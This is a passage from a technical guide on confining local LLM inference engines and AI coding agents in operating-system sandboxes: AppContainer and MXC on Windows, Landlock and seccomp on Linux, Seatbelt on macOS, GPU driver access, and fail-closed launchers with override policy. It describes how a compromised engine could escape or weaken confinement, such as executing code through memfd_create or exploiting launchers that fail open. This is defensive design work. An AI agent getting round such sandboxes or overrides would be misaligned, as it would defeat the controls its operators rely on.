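The following pseudocode applies the llama-server policy. It uses a random container name and a weights file that the user owns. The launcher checks the result of every call and stops if one fails.

```
# Identity
name = "local-engine-" + random_text()
sid  = create_appcontainer_profile(name)

# File reads: the engine, its libraries and the weights
# File writes: no grant, so only the private folder
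grant(sid, read + run, "C:\Engine")
grant(sid, read, "C:\Models\example\weights.gguf")

job = create_job()
job.max_processes = 1              # processes: no children
job.max_memory    = 10 GB          # memory: a fixed cap
job.kill_on_close = true           # lifetime: ends with launcher

p = create_process(
  "C:\Engine\llama-server.exe",
  "--model C:\Models\example\weights.gguf
   --device none --host 127.0.0.1 --port 8081
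   --offline --cache-ram 2048",
  container    = sid,
  capabilities = none,             # outgoing: none
  less_privileged = true,          # file reads: stricter variant
  child_policy = restricted,       # processes: no children
  handles      = [stdin, stdout, stderr],
  environment  = [SystemRoot, LLAMA_API_KEY],
  suspended    = true)

assign_to_job(job, p)
resume(p)

# After the engine has stopped
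remove_grants(sid)
delete_appcontainer_profile(name)
```

The launcher creates the process suspended, so none of the process's own code runs before it is assigned to the job. O'Reilly's *Placing a Process in a Job* explains that a process that began running at once would briefly be outside the job and could do things the job is meant to prevent. If the assignment fails, the launcher must end the suspended process instead of resuming it. The container, its capabilities and the child-process policy don't have this gap, because they are part of the process from its creation.

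The handle list lets the engine inherit only the three standard channels. For environment variables, MXC requests a fresh block from Windows that omits those of the parent process, and Holmwood concludes that none of them leak in. But the block still contains the variables that Windows stores permanently for the user, where people often keep API keys. The pseudocode therefore lists the variables by hand. A real engine may need one or two more besides `SystemRoot`, the location of the Windows directory.

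Because the container has no server capability, it also blocks connections from other machines, even if a compromised engine starts listening on every network interface. The job's memory limit counts memory that the engine allocates, but not a weights file that it only maps from disk. The 10 GB cap from the Linux example is therefore loose, and the developer can lower it after measuring a normal run.

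The launcher starts the bridge the same way, in the same container but with its own job, and passes it the pipes to the relay. The launcher removes the grants and the profile only after both programs have ended.

If the server has no window, the launcher can also block the process from calling win32k, the large part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics. A compromised engine then has less kernel code to attack. Some libraries depend on win32k, so the setting needs to be tested with the actual build.

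### Microsoft's newer isolation for desktop programs

Windows can create the container for developers who ship a signed desktop app. Microsoft documents that, since Windows 10 version 2004, an app in an MSIX package (Microsoft's installation format) can declare in its manifest that it runs in an AppContainer. Windows then blocks any access the manifest doesn't grant.

In 2023 Microsoft announced Win32 app isolation, a variant for existing desktop programs. In January 2026 Microsoft's overview still listed it as a preview that requires Windows 11 version 24H2. Its profiler runs a program without blocking anything and logs the capabilities the program would need. According to PowerShell Gallery's *MSIX.AppIsolation.ps1*, a packaging script that supports both forms, Win32 app isolation prompts the user for consent when a program lacks access, whereas the older form refuses. Refusal is better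 for an inference engine, because a compromised engine could request access to the user's documents and the user would have little basis for a decision.

MXC is the more important development. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced it in June as an early preview. A developer writes one policy covering files, network access and use of the desktop, and MXC translates that policy into the host operating system's controls. On Windows, the default is a process container based on AppContainer. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* gives October 7, 2026 as the date of MXC's general availability.

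During the preview, the project's description warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". The team removed this warning the day before the stable release without changing any of the isolation mechanisms, according to the notes *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*. The notes still describe MXC as a guardrail against accidents, which seems sensible until outside researchers have tested it.

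JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) lists LM Studio, a desktop app built on llama.cpp, among the tools that support MXC. This doesn't show that LM Studio confines its engine, because Microsoft presents MXC as a sandbox for agents, and a product could support it by confining only the commands a model generates.

A launcher could nevertheless put llama-server in an MXC process container. The underlying Windows call accepts read-only folders and an empty capability list. It fails if it cannot resolve a requested capability because, according to Microsoft, continuing would produce a different sandbox from the one the caller requested. But the documented fields don't include a child-process policy or a memory cap. The launcher can supply the cap by first placing itself in a job, because a parent job's limits also apply to the jobs beneath it. An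 active-process limit on that job would have to count the launcher too. The call does not let the engine inherit handles, and the loopback problem presumably remains because the container is an AppContainer.

Microsoft labels that call experimental, so a product should use the stable MXC library instead. The mechanism MXC uses depends on the machine. In the June source, MXC used the new Windows call where it was available and otherwise fell back to a classic AppContainer with edited access lists. Crabbox is a tool that runs commands in MXC. Its documentation, *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, describes a check that launches a harmless sandbox, because querying MXC for what the machine supports is not enough.

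MXC can also help developers write a policy. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes a learning mode that blocks and records forbidden access, and a permissive mode that records it but allows it. Only the learning mode is suitable for a weights file of unknown origin. Administrators will later be able to impose their own limits through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service.

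For now, a launcher that builds its own AppContainer is the better choice for an inference engine because it works on older Windows versions and can ban child processes. MXC saves much of the work of writing and maintaining such a launcher, and would be the better choice if Microsoft added that ban and a supported way to serve local clients.

### The three systems compared

The same llama-server policy is easiest to express on macOS, where one short profile covers everything except memory, but Apple does not support such profiles. Linux takes more code and care, but every mechanism is documented and local clients can connect without a relay. Windows provides supported mechanisms for all four denials and has the simplest memory cap, but serving clients on the same machine is its weak point. The macOS column describes a custom Seatbelt profile.

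| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egress | seccomp refuses `connect` and sockets other than plain TCP, or an empty network namespace | No rule for outgoing connections | AppContainer without network capabilities, enforced by the firewall |
| File writes | Landlock, plus seccomp for changes to permissions | No rule for writing | AppContainer, except its private folder |
| Child processes | seccomp refuses new processes but allows threads | No rule for `process-fork` | Child-process policy and a job limit of one |
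| Extra privileges | `no_new_privs` and no capabilities | Ordinary account, and no other program may run | Ordinary account at Low integrity, or a restricted token |
| Memory cap | systemd | None in Seatbelt | Job object |
| Administrator rights | Not for Landlock or seccomp; sometimes for namespaces; yes for a system service | No | No, except for firewall rules and loopback exemptions |
| Local clients over loopback | Can connect, unless the engine has its own network namespace | Can connect to the port that the profile allows | Blocked by default; need a bridge or an exemption |
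| Inheritance by children | Yes | Yes | Yes for the container and the job |
| Can a running process confine itself? | Yes, but it must cover every thread | Yes, once, with `sandbox_init` | Partly: it can drop privileges, lower its integrity level and join a job, but cannot enter an AppContainer |

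## Giving a confined engine the graphics processor

The worked examples all start llama-server with `--device none`, which keeps the computation on the CPU. Most people who run models locally want the graphics processor (GPU), which is often around ten times faster. GPU access is the hardest permission to grant because the engine has to load the manufacturer's driver libraries, send commands to the driver that a simple filter cannot inspect, and sometimes compile code while it runs. The sandbox can still deny all egress, and for llama-server it can also keep most of the other three denials.

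### What running on the CPU costs

Most models read nearly all of their weights from memory to produce each token, so memory speed limits how fast they generate text. A desktop computer with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory can read at most 89.6 GB per second, which allows about 18 tokens per second with the 5 GB model from the worked example. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card reads its own memory at about 1,008 GB per second, which allows about 200 tokens per second. These are upper limits calculated from hardware specifications, and real speeds are lower on both.

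The gap between CPU and GPU is usually wider when the engine reads a prompt, because arithmetic speed is the limit. A 5 GB model file typically holds about 8 billion parameters, and each prompt token takes about two operations per parameter, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 64 trillion operations. A CPU that sustains one trillion operations per second would need about a minute, and a GPU that sustains 50 trillion would need just over a second.

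Running on the CPU is therefore tolerable for short questions to a small model, but slow for long documents or coding. On Apple's own chips, the CPU and GPU share the same memory, so the gap in writing speed between them is smaller. llama.cpp's benchmark program, llama-bench, can time both on the actual machine.

### Why driver calls are hard to filter

A GPU driver is split between the kernel and libraries that the engine loads into its own process. On Linux, these libraries open device files and send commands through the `ioctl` system call. gVisor is a sandbox that runs Linux programs on a substitute kernel. Its design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists the files that Nvidia's libraries need: `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, one numbered file per card such as `/dev/nvidia0`, and a read-only information file under `/proc`.

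An `ioctl` call contains a command number and usually the memory address of a block of parameters. A seccomp filter can check the number but cannot read the block. That leaves much of Nvidia's interface unfiltered, because one of its commands, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, is a wrapper for many others. The number of the inner command is in the parameter block. Landlock has even coarser control, since version 5 and later can only allow or refuse all of a driver's own commands on a device file.

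The launcher also cannot open the device files in advance and then deny access to their paths. Files opened before Landlock takes effect stay usable, as Salaün explains, but Nvidia's libraries open a new device file each time they map some of the card's memory into the process. The engine then exchanges data with the card through that mapped memory, and no system call filter can inspect that data.

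A program between the engine and the driver can filter commands more precisely. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a proxy that copies each command's parameters into its own memory and forwards only the commands and inner commands it supports. gVisor reports negligible overhead for GPU-heavy work. The parameter layouts can change with any driver release, so the proxy supports only selected driver versions and requires an exact match. It also supports only certain GPU models, though consumer cards of the same generations will probably work. The engine can still reach flaws in the commands that the proxy forwards, and the proxy does not check which memory the card reads and writes directly.

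The Android Open Source Project's *GPU syscall filtering* documents a simpler, SELinux-based filter for Android 16 QPR2. Phone makers can use it to block obsolete commands and those meant for driver development, and to reserve profiling commands for developers. This keeps some code out of an attacker's reach without a proxy, but someone has to sort each driver's commands into these groups.

### Code compiled while the engine runs

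CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, lets a program include GPU code in two forms: machine code for a particular generation of cards, and an intermediate code called PTX. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?*, the driver first looks for matching machine code. If it finds none, it compiles the PTX, or returns an error if there is no suitable PTX.

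The driver saves the result to make the next start faster. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables*, the default location is `~/.nv/ComputeCache` on Linux and `%APPDATA%\NVIDIA\ComputeCache` on Windows, with a limit of 1 GiB on desktops and servers. The worked policy forbids these writes because the user's other CUDA programs share that directory by default, so a compromised engine could try to replace GPU code that they load later.

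Setting `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE=1` removes the need to write to the compilation cache, but the driver then has to compile the GPU code again at every start. Building the engine with machine code for the user's card avoids this compilation. NVIDIA recommends such builds for clusters where the cache is on a slow network drive. If `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1` is also set, missing machine code causes an error instead of a silent compilation.

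That error may appear late, because CUDA normally loads each piece of GPU code when the program first uses it. Setting `CUDA_MODULE_LOADING=EAGER` during testing loads everything at the start and exposes the problem sooner. Compiling in advance means the developer has to build for each supported generation of cards, and a newer card may not work until the next build.

None of this requires a directory the CPU can run programs from, because the compiled code runs on the GPU. vLLM does need one in many configurations, because it uses PyTorch and Triton (a compiler for GPU code), which can also generate small CPU libraries and start other compilers as child processes. For such servers, the Go package documented on pkg.go.dev has a setting that lets programs run from an in-memory scratch directory. The setting is off by default, and the rest of the container's file system stays read-only either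 way.

The two engines can therefore keep different denials in force on a GPU:

| Denial | llama-server | vLLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egress | Fully | Fully, with a private network for its own processes |
| File writes | Except device files and thread names | Also needs a scratch directory, often executable |
| Child processes | Fully, if an administrator prepares the driver first | Must allow its workers and usually compilers |
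| Extra privileges | Fully | Fully |

vLLM can recover part of this by compiling during a separate warm-up run and then serving from a read-only copy of the results. The warm-up should use a trusted model, and any change to the engine, driver or model can make another one necessary.

### NVIDIA and AMD on Linux

For an Nvidia card, the service file in the worked example needs these changes:

```
# Devices: replaces PrivateDevices=yes
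DevicePolicy=closed
DeviceAllow=/dev/nvidiactl rw
DeviceAllow=/dev/nvidia0 rw
DeviceAllow=/dev/nvidia-uvm rw

# GPU code: no compilation and no cache
Environment=CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1 CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE=1
```

The launcher needs a few more rules, and llama-server's `--device none` becomes `--device CUDA0`:

```
r.allow(read, [driver_libraries,
               "/proc/driver/nvidia/params"])
r.allow(read + write + device commands,
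        ["/dev/nvidiactl", "/dev/nvidia0", "/dev/nvidia-uvm"])
r.allow(write, "/proc/<own process number>/task")
                                      # thread names
f.error(EPERM, memfd_create with the MFD_EXEC flag)
                                      # processes: no hidden programs
```

The rule for `/proc` is there because CUDA writes the names of its threads to files in that directory as it starts. In OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for AI agents, *fix(sandbox): restore GPU procfs baseline* (elezar, 2026) made all of `/proc` writable whenever a user requests a GPU. File permissions still protect system settings there, but the engine could, for example, mark the user's other programs as the first to be killed when memory runs out. The launcher can allow writes to only the engine's own directory, which it knows in advance because `execve` keeps its process number. This narrower rule needs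 testing with the actual driver.

CUDA also calls `memfd_create`, which creates a file that exists only in memory. If a filter blocks this call, CUDA fails to start, though Nvidia's status tool and programs that use Vulkan, another GPU interface, may still work. If the filter allows it, a compromised engine could write a program to such a file and replace itself with that program, because Landlock's path rules do not cover these files and the launcher has to leave `execve` available. The other restrictions would still apply. On Linux 6.3 and later, an administrator can set `vm.memfd_noexec` to 1, which makes these files non-executable unless the call specifies otherwise. The last rule above blocks calls that do.

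The driver may also need setup outside the sandbox. In *Unrelaibale cuInit with sandboxes and containers*, a user reports that CUDA failed in every container after each restart of the machine, while Vulkan worked. A likely cause is that nothing had loaded the `nvidia-uvm` part of the driver, which CUDA needs. CUDA normally loads it by starting `nvidia-modprobe`, a small program that runs as root through its set-user-ID bit. The sandbox in the worked example blocks this with both `no_new_privs` and the ban on child processes. An administrator should therefore run `nvidia-modprobe` at boot, before the engine starts.

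CUDA may also try to create a Unix socket, which the example filter refuses. If start-up fails for that reason, the filter can allow Unix stream sockets and still refuse `connect`. On a machine with several cards, `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES` selects which ones CUDA uses. A compromised engine can ignore that variable, so the rules should name only the device files the engine needs. The memory cap in the service file does not apply to the card's memory.

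AMD's ROCm libraries use `/dev/kfd` and a file under `/dev/dri`, usually `renderD128`. The engine's account often has to belong to the `render` group to open them. llama.cpp can also reach AMD cards through Vulkan, usually with the open-source Mesa library. Metzger (2025) describes how Mesa compiles GPU code and then calls the kernel driver through `ioctl`. The compilation happens inside the engine's process, so the ban on child processes can stay. An environment variable turns off Mesa's cache. *Add seccomp-BPF syscall filter for job isolation* describes a much stricter filter than the one in the worked example. The stricter filter allows about 150 system calls and blocks the rest, but it still has to allow `ioctl` for the GPU driver.

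### Whether GPU use rules out a sandbox

llamafile skips its sandbox whenever it loads a GPU back end, which suggests that users must choose between speed and any confinement at all. Other products show that this is not so on Linux. gVisor's proxy runs CUDA programs while the rest of its sandbox stays in place. OpenShell also keeps several kernel restrictions on a GPU process. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, these include Landlock, a seccomp filter, an ordinary user account and a network namespace from which the only way out is a filtering proxy.

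Some of the restrictions change when a GPU is added, though. In March 2026 NVIDIA advertised that adding a GPU leaves every OpenShell control as it was, but less than three months later elezar's change made `/proc` writable for GPU users. OpenShell also blocks the `memfd_create` system call, which broke CUDA in OpenShell versions 0.0.53 and 0.0.54. NVIDIA has not verified that its Kubernetes plugin works with user namespaces, which OpenShell leaves off by default. It is therefore worth testing a vendor's claim that GPU mode is sandboxed by running a real GPU program under that exact configuration and checking which rules remain.

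### Metal on macOS

Metal is Apple's interface to the GPU. An engine that uses it connects to the graphics driver through IOKit, the macOS system for device access, and uses a system service to compile GPU code. The example Seatbelt profile blocks both, so it needs an `iokit-open` rule for the graphics driver and a `mach-lookup` rule for the compiler service, `com.apple.MTLCompilerService`. These names can change with the chip and the version of macOS, so the developer should take them from the log of blocked operations.

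Each rule should name a single driver or service, so that the engine still cannot use other drivers or services to act on its behalf. The system starts the compiler in a separate process, so the profile can still deny `process-fork`. Metal may also try to save compiled code in a cache directory. The developer should test whether the engine runs without that directory before allowing writes to it.

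A user describes the opposite experience on Apple's developer forum, in *How can a local AI agent use MLX/Metal unattended on macOS*. A speech recognition program built on MLX, Apple's machine learning library, could not reach the GPU inside the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex, but worked once the user let it run outside. The user did not know which layer had blocked access. This is weak evidence against sandboxing Metal, since Mac App Store apps routinely use it inside App Sandbox, and Docker changed its Seatbelt profile to accommodate vllm-metal, a version of vLLM for Apple's GPUs. The Codex profile probably lacked the necessary rules.

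### GPUs on Windows

On Windows, GPU libraries reach the driver through win32k system calls, so the launcher has to drop the optional block on those calls. It can keep the job object and the ban on child processes.

A program in an AppContainer can in principle use the GPU, because Microsoft Store games run in one and use Direct3D, Microsoft's graphics interface. CUDA and Vulkan need to be tested in an AppContainer with the actual driver. The stricter LPAC is more likely to block a file or registry key that the driver reads. If it does, the next thing to try is an ordinary AppContainer. The engine cannot write to CUDA's default cache from an LPAC or an ordinary AppContainer, so the launcher should turn the cache off or use `CUDA_CACHE_PATH` to move it to the container's private folder.

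### Choosing between the options

| Option | Speed | Access to the GPU driver | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPU only | Often a tenth or less | None | Slow replies, especially to long prompts |
| Device access, other denials kept | Full | All commands open to an ordinary user | More kernel code within an attacker's reach |
| Device access with GPU code compiled in advance | Full | The same | A build for each generation of cards |
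| Filtering proxy such as gVisor's | Nearly full | Supported commands only | Linux only, with selected cards and drivers |
| Separate GPU process | Nearly full | From that process only | Changes to the engine |
| Virtual machine with its own card | Nearly full | Through the guest's driver | A whole card, and a harder set-up |

Browsers such as Chromium limit this risk with a separate GPU process. One process handles untrusted content, and the other talks to the driver and accepts only a limited set of requests. An inference engine could likewise parse the weights file and web requests in a process without device access. llama-server has no safe option for this. Its RPC server can move GPU work to another process, but its developers call that component fragile and insecure. vLLM already separates its API server from its GPU workers, so a launcher can deny the API server access to the devices,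 but the workers still load the weights.

With a virtual machine, the host gives the whole card to a guest system, which loads its own driver. A flaw in that driver then endangers the guest's kernel before the host's, a benefit discussed in "Deciding when a shared kernel is not enough". The host needs an IOMMU, which is hardware that limits the memory the card can reach, and it usually needs a second GPU for its own screen. Apple's virtualization software does not offer this passthrough on Macs.

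For llama-server on Linux with an Nvidia card, the best default is to allow access to the GPU device and compile the GPU code in advance. The engine then runs at full speed, and the sandbox is loosened little beyond allowing access to the driver. For a weights file from a doubtful source, running on the CPU is safer, and a short trial will show whether it is fast enough.

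## Starting the engine only when isolation is in force

Any of the mechanisms described so far can be unavailable on a given machine. The kernel may be too old, an administrator may have turned off user namespaces, or a macOS update may have broken the Seatbelt profile. A fail-closed launcher starts the engine only if it can establish every restriction on a list called the required set. A fail-open launcher starts the engine even if it can't establish some of them, with or without a warning.

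### Where the principle comes from

The idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They argue that if a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user soon finds that something doesn't work, whereas a forgotten prohibition can stay hidden because everything goes on working.

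Saltzer and Schroeder had individual requests in mind, such as opening a file. A fail-closed launcher applies the same rule to starting the engine. Another of their principles, that a system should check every access, supports this extension because it also covers initialization, recovery and shutdown.

MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes the opposite behaviour, failing open. *CWE-636* defines this as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than the alternatives. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the intended machine. If its address table overflows, the switch may broadcast all traffic to every machine, which keeps the network working but lets an eavesdropper read everything. MITRE attributes such designs to a wish to "fail functional" and save on support costs. *CWE-455* covers the narrower case of a program that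 keeps running after a security error during start-up.

AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in a server that lets AI assistants run commands on a user's Amazon cloud account. Users could give the server a policy that blocked certain operations, and at start-up the server loaded the data it needed to enforce that policy. If loading failed, for instance because of a poor connection, the server skipped the policy check on every request until someone restarted it. The server had fail-closed modes that prevented this, but users had to turn them on. The cloud account's own permissions still applied, which limited the damage. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.3.47.

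### The start-up sequence

A fail-closed launcher works through these steps and exits at the first failure:

1. Read the required set from a file that the engine cannot change. An unknown setting counts as a failure, because a misspelt restriction would otherwise disappear.
2. Check that this machine has a mechanism for each required restriction.
3. Apply the restrictions in the order the operating system needs, and check the result of every call.
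4. Run self-tests, which are attempts from inside the sandbox at things the kernel should refuse, such as connecting to another machine. "Testing that each denial holds" explains how to design them.
5. Start the engine, which parses the weights file.
6. Open the port to clients.
7. Report that the engine is ready.

The check in step 2 mainly helps the launcher produce a clear error message. A mechanism can be present but fail when used, as Ubuntu's restricted user namespaces do, so the launcher still has to apply the restrictions and test them.

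On Linux and macOS, the launcher can apply the restrictions to itself, run the tests and then replace itself with the engine, so the tests run under the same restrictions that the engine inherits. On macOS, the launcher has to call `sandbox_init` directly, because `sandbox-exec` starts the program immediately after applying the restrictions. Once the launcher has replaced itself with the engine, it can no longer report anything, so a parent process or the service manager has to wait for the engine's health check to succeed.

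On Windows, a running process cannot enter an AppContainer, so the launcher first starts a small test program in the same container and with the same settings as the engine. This is slightly weaker evidence that the engine is isolated, because a bug could give the engine different settings. Using one function to start both programs reduces that risk.

llama-server may open its port while it is still loading the model. That is safe, since the engine is already inside the sandbox, but clients should wait for the health check. If the launcher uses a relay, it can keep the relay's port closed until then.

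The launcher's code should also refuse to start the engine by default. MITRE describes a program that looks up a user's ID number. If the lookup fails, the variable stays empty and the programming language treats it as 0, which is the administrator's ID. The launcher's record of whether the sandbox is in force should therefore begin as "no", and the code should start the engine in only one place, after all the checks.

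vetto, an open-source launcher for AI coding agents, follows most of this sequence. It exits if it cannot build the sandbox that the user requested, and its documentation states that there is no fallback to an unconfined process anywhere in the code. Every failed set-up step on Linux stops the launch. Self-tests are optional, though. The user has to add `--verify`, which makes vetto try to get past its own restrictions first and refuse to start the agent if it succeeds. vetto dates from August 2026 and has one maintainer and no external security audit, so it is a better model for the design than a proven product.

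### Why the sandbox comes before the weights

Landlock's developers recommend it for trusted programs that read complex and possibly malicious files, and an engine loading weights from an unknown source fits that description. If the engine parses the file before entering the sandbox, a malicious file can take control of the engine while it still has all the user's rights. The compromised engine could then send the user's SSH keys to another machine.

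The attacker's code can also open files before the sandbox takes effect. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) notes that these files stay unrestricted afterwards. A child process that the code starts before then also escapes the sandbox. If the engine is supposed to confine itself, the attacker's code can skip that step and report that it succeeded.

The launcher can also end up parsing untrusted data outside any sandbox if it reads the weights file's metadata to show the model's name or calculate a memory cap. A hostile file can declare false sizes in that metadata, as in the Ollama leak. The launcher can instead take these details from a separate file written by whoever approved the model, or read them with a small parser that runs in its own sandbox. Hashing the weights file is much safer than parsing it, because the launcher treats the contents as plain bytes.

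### When only part of the sandbox takes effect

On an older kernel, a sandbox may start with some of its restrictions missing, which is harder to detect than a complete failure. By default, Landlock's Rust library applies the restrictions the kernel supports and drops the rest. It reports whether the sandbox is fully enforced, partially enforced or not enforced.

localgpt's code shows how a program can mishandle these results. Its sandbox is for shell commands that a model writes, not for an inference engine, but it faces the same decision at start-up. The function that localgpt uses to apply Landlock returns an error if the result is "not enforced". If the result is "partially enforced", it prints a message and continues. The message does not name the missing rights. On Linux 5.15, for example, which has Landlock version 1, a confined command can still empty files that it has no permission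 to write to.

The function's caller catches the "not enforced" error, prints it and continues. It treats a failed seccomp filter the same way. Only a failure to set `no_new_privs` stops the command. If both Landlock and the seccomp filter fail, the model's command runs with the user's ordinary access to files and the network. Someone who read only the inner function would wrongly conclude that localgpt refuses to run without Landlock, so a reviewer of any launcher has to follow each error up to the point where the program starts.

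localgpt also ignores errors when it adds individual Landlock rules, but that is harmless. Each rule grants access to a path, so losing one leaves the command with less access. Losing the whole ruleset leaves it with more. This is the difference that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Even "fully enforced" can mislead, because it means only that the kernel accepted every restriction the program requested. localgpt uses Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block network access. If Landlock succeeded and seccomp failed, the result would still be "fully enforced", although nothing was blocking network access. A different problem is that octomind logs "Sandbox active" for both full and partial enforcement, with the difference in brackets.

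Schröder's *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) is about language models that learn from problems they set themselves. Its software also runs shell commands for AI agents attempting coding tasks, but refuses to run them unless the kernel has at least Landlock version 4, the first with rules for TCP. A separate socket filter blocks UDP. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025), which includes a security audit of Landlock for scientific computing services, also found that UDP needed a second mechanism.

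This minimum is lower than the version 6 that Wang and Zheng's Sandlock requires, partly because Schröder's software runs each command in a private process namespace, where the command cannot signal the user's other programs. Sandlock relies on Landlock version 6 to block such signals. The appropriate minimum version therefore depends on which other mechanisms are in use, so a launcher that supports several kinds of machine should not use the version number as its policy.

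### Required and desired restrictions

It is better for the policy to list what the engine must be unable to do and leave the choice of mechanism to the launcher. The required set can then stay the same on every machine. A second list, the desired set, contains restrictions that the launcher applies where it can. For the llama-server example, the two lists could be:

```
required:
  egress           no outgoing connections, by any protocol
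  inbound          no connections from other machines
  file reads       only the listed paths
  file writes      none, including emptying a file
  child processes  none
  other programs   no signals to them, no reading their memory
  privileges       no more than an ordinary user has

desired:
  memory           at most 10 GB
  egress backup    a second mechanism also blocks egress
```

The launcher refuses to start the engine if a required restriction has no working mechanism. If the missing restriction is desired but not required, the launcher starts the engine and reports that it is missing.

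To decide whether a restriction belongs in the required set, the administrator can ask whether people would still trust the engine with their prompts if they knew the restriction was missing. An engine without a memory cap might slow down or crash the machine, but the missing cap would not expose anyone's prompts. A laptop's owner may accept the risk of a slowdown or crash, while the administrator of a shared server may want to require the cap.

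Landlock's Rust library lets a developer express this distinction in code. Landlock's *CompatLevel* defines three levels. `HardRequirement` returns an error if the kernel lacks a requested feature, and `BestEffort` silently drops the feature. `SoftRequirement` is less strict than its name suggests. If the kernel does not support the request, the library silently ignores all of it, and the program has to check the final status to find out. In outline, the launcher's ruleset would be:

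```
ruleset
  .level(HardRequirement)
  .handle(file access up to version 3)
  .handle(TCP bind, TCP connect)             # version 4
  .handle(outside signals)                   # version 6
  .level(BestEffort)
  .handle(device commands)                   # version 5
  .handle(UDP)                               # version 10
```

Landlock's restriction on UDP can be best-effort because the seccomp filter already blocks UDP. Its restriction on signals can also be best-effort on machines where the engine has its own user account, because ordinary Linux permissions already stop the engine from signalling the user's programs.

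A fail-closed launcher guarantees only the protections in its required set, which can be weak. On macOS, vetto requires that file writes and network access be blocked, but it lets the agent read almost everything. According to its documentation, any rule on current macOS that allows reads from only part of the file tree makes the confined program abort. The real cause may be narrower, such as the missing access to the root directory that stopped the helper discussed on Apple's forum. vetto at least documents the gap, so users know that only the network block keeps their SSH keys from leaving the machine.

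### Error messages, exit codes and restarts

A refusal is only useful if the person who sees it can tell what to do next. The message should name the missing restriction, the mechanism it needs and a remedy. On a laptop with Linux 6.1, where an ordinary user runs the launcher, it might read:

```
Engine not started: 3 required restrictions are missing.

  file writes      cannot stop the engine emptying files
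                   (needs Landlock 3; this kernel has 2)
  other programs   cannot block signals
                   (needs Landlock 6; this kernel has 2)
  inbound          cannot block other machines
                   (needs an address filter or firewall rule)

To fix all three, ask an administrator to install the
system service.
```

A separate command for checking the machine lets people find out whether the engine will start before they download a large model. Sandlock and vetto both have one. `vetto doctor` lists what the kernel supports, and with `--fix` it prints the commands that would supply the missing parts on Linux.

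These details belong in the local terminal or log. MITRE advises against showing sensitive error messages to a potential attacker, so network clients should see only that no server is running.

Scripts need an exit code that distinguishes a refusal from a crash. vetto documents a fixed set of codes so that other programs can react to them. On Unix systems, 78 is the conventional code for a configuration error and would suit a refusal. A script that receives it should alert someone and should never start llama-server without the launcher.

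Service managers often restart a program that has failed. This helps if the cause was temporary, as with the AWS server, where a restart on a good connection restored the policy check. It cannot add a missing feature to the kernel. By default, systemd gives up after five starts in ten seconds, but a service that waits five seconds between attempts never reaches that limit. It will go on trying and fill the log with the same message. These settings restart the engine after a crash but not after a refusal:

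```
Restart=on-failure
RestartSec=5
RestartPreventExitStatus=78
```

A launcher that may meet temporary faults should use a second exit code for those, so that systemd retries them.

### Who may override a refusal

Some people will need to run the engine on a machine that cannot fully confine it, for example to try a trusted model on an old server. If the launcher doesn't allow this, they can run llama-server directly and lose every restriction. An override that drops one named restriction does less harm. Schröder's software, for example, normally refuses to run commands if it cannot create a user namespace, but the operator can choose to let those commands use the host's `/proc` directory instead.

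Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has wider overrides, with some limits. Its documented `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting controls whether a command that fails inside the sandbox can run outside it. Organisations can enforce sandboxing for all their developers through centrally managed settings. Another option turns off the agent's permission prompts, but on Linux and macOS Claude Code won't start as root with that option on.

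Who may override the launcher's refusal to start the engine depends on who owns the machine. The owner of a personal laptop can always bypass the launcher, so the override there only has to prevent accidents. The owner should have to type it for each run, and the launcher should not save it. On a company's machine, the override should be in a file that only administrators can change. An environment variable is a poor choice in both cases because the launcher may inherit it unnoticed from another program. AI agents that use the engine should not be able to set the override.

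The launcher should log who used the override and which restriction it dropped, and the chat program should show a warning for as long as the engine runs. The launcher should not allow anyone to override the egress restriction for a weights file from an unknown source. Anyone whose machine cannot enforce that restriction should run the file in a virtual machine or on a different computer.

A loose policy can have the same effect as an override. vetto never starts an agent after failing to build the sandbox, but it includes a profile called `permissive` and a preset called `yolo`. An organisation that forbids overrides must therefore also control the policy. vetto lets administrators reject policy files that lack a valid digital signature.

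### Losing isolation after the start

Restrictions attached to the engine's process last as long as the process does, but an administrator or another program can delete a firewall rule while the engine is running. If the required restrictions depend on such a rule, a small monitor outside the sandbox should test the rule regularly and stop the engine if the test fails. A warning is not enough, because prompts could leave the machine before anyone reads it.

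A restriction that the launcher enforces also ends if the launcher crashes, as could happen with the memory cap on macOS. A job object solves this on Windows. On macOS, vetto starts a second process that kills the agent if someone forcibly ends vetto. This protection is best-effort, according to its documentation, and vetto reports an error if it cannot set up the second process.

Losing a monitor that only records events is less serious. If vetto's activity logs stop, the sandbox is no weaker, because the kernel enforces it. The launcher can report the loss and leave the engine running.

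The engine can also restart without the sandbox. A desktop shortcut or an update script may start llama-server directly, so an administrator should set file permissions that let only the launcher's account run it. The launcher should repeat every check at each start, because a system update may have changed what the machine supports. Saltzer and Schroeder were similarly sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

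### The case for starting anyway

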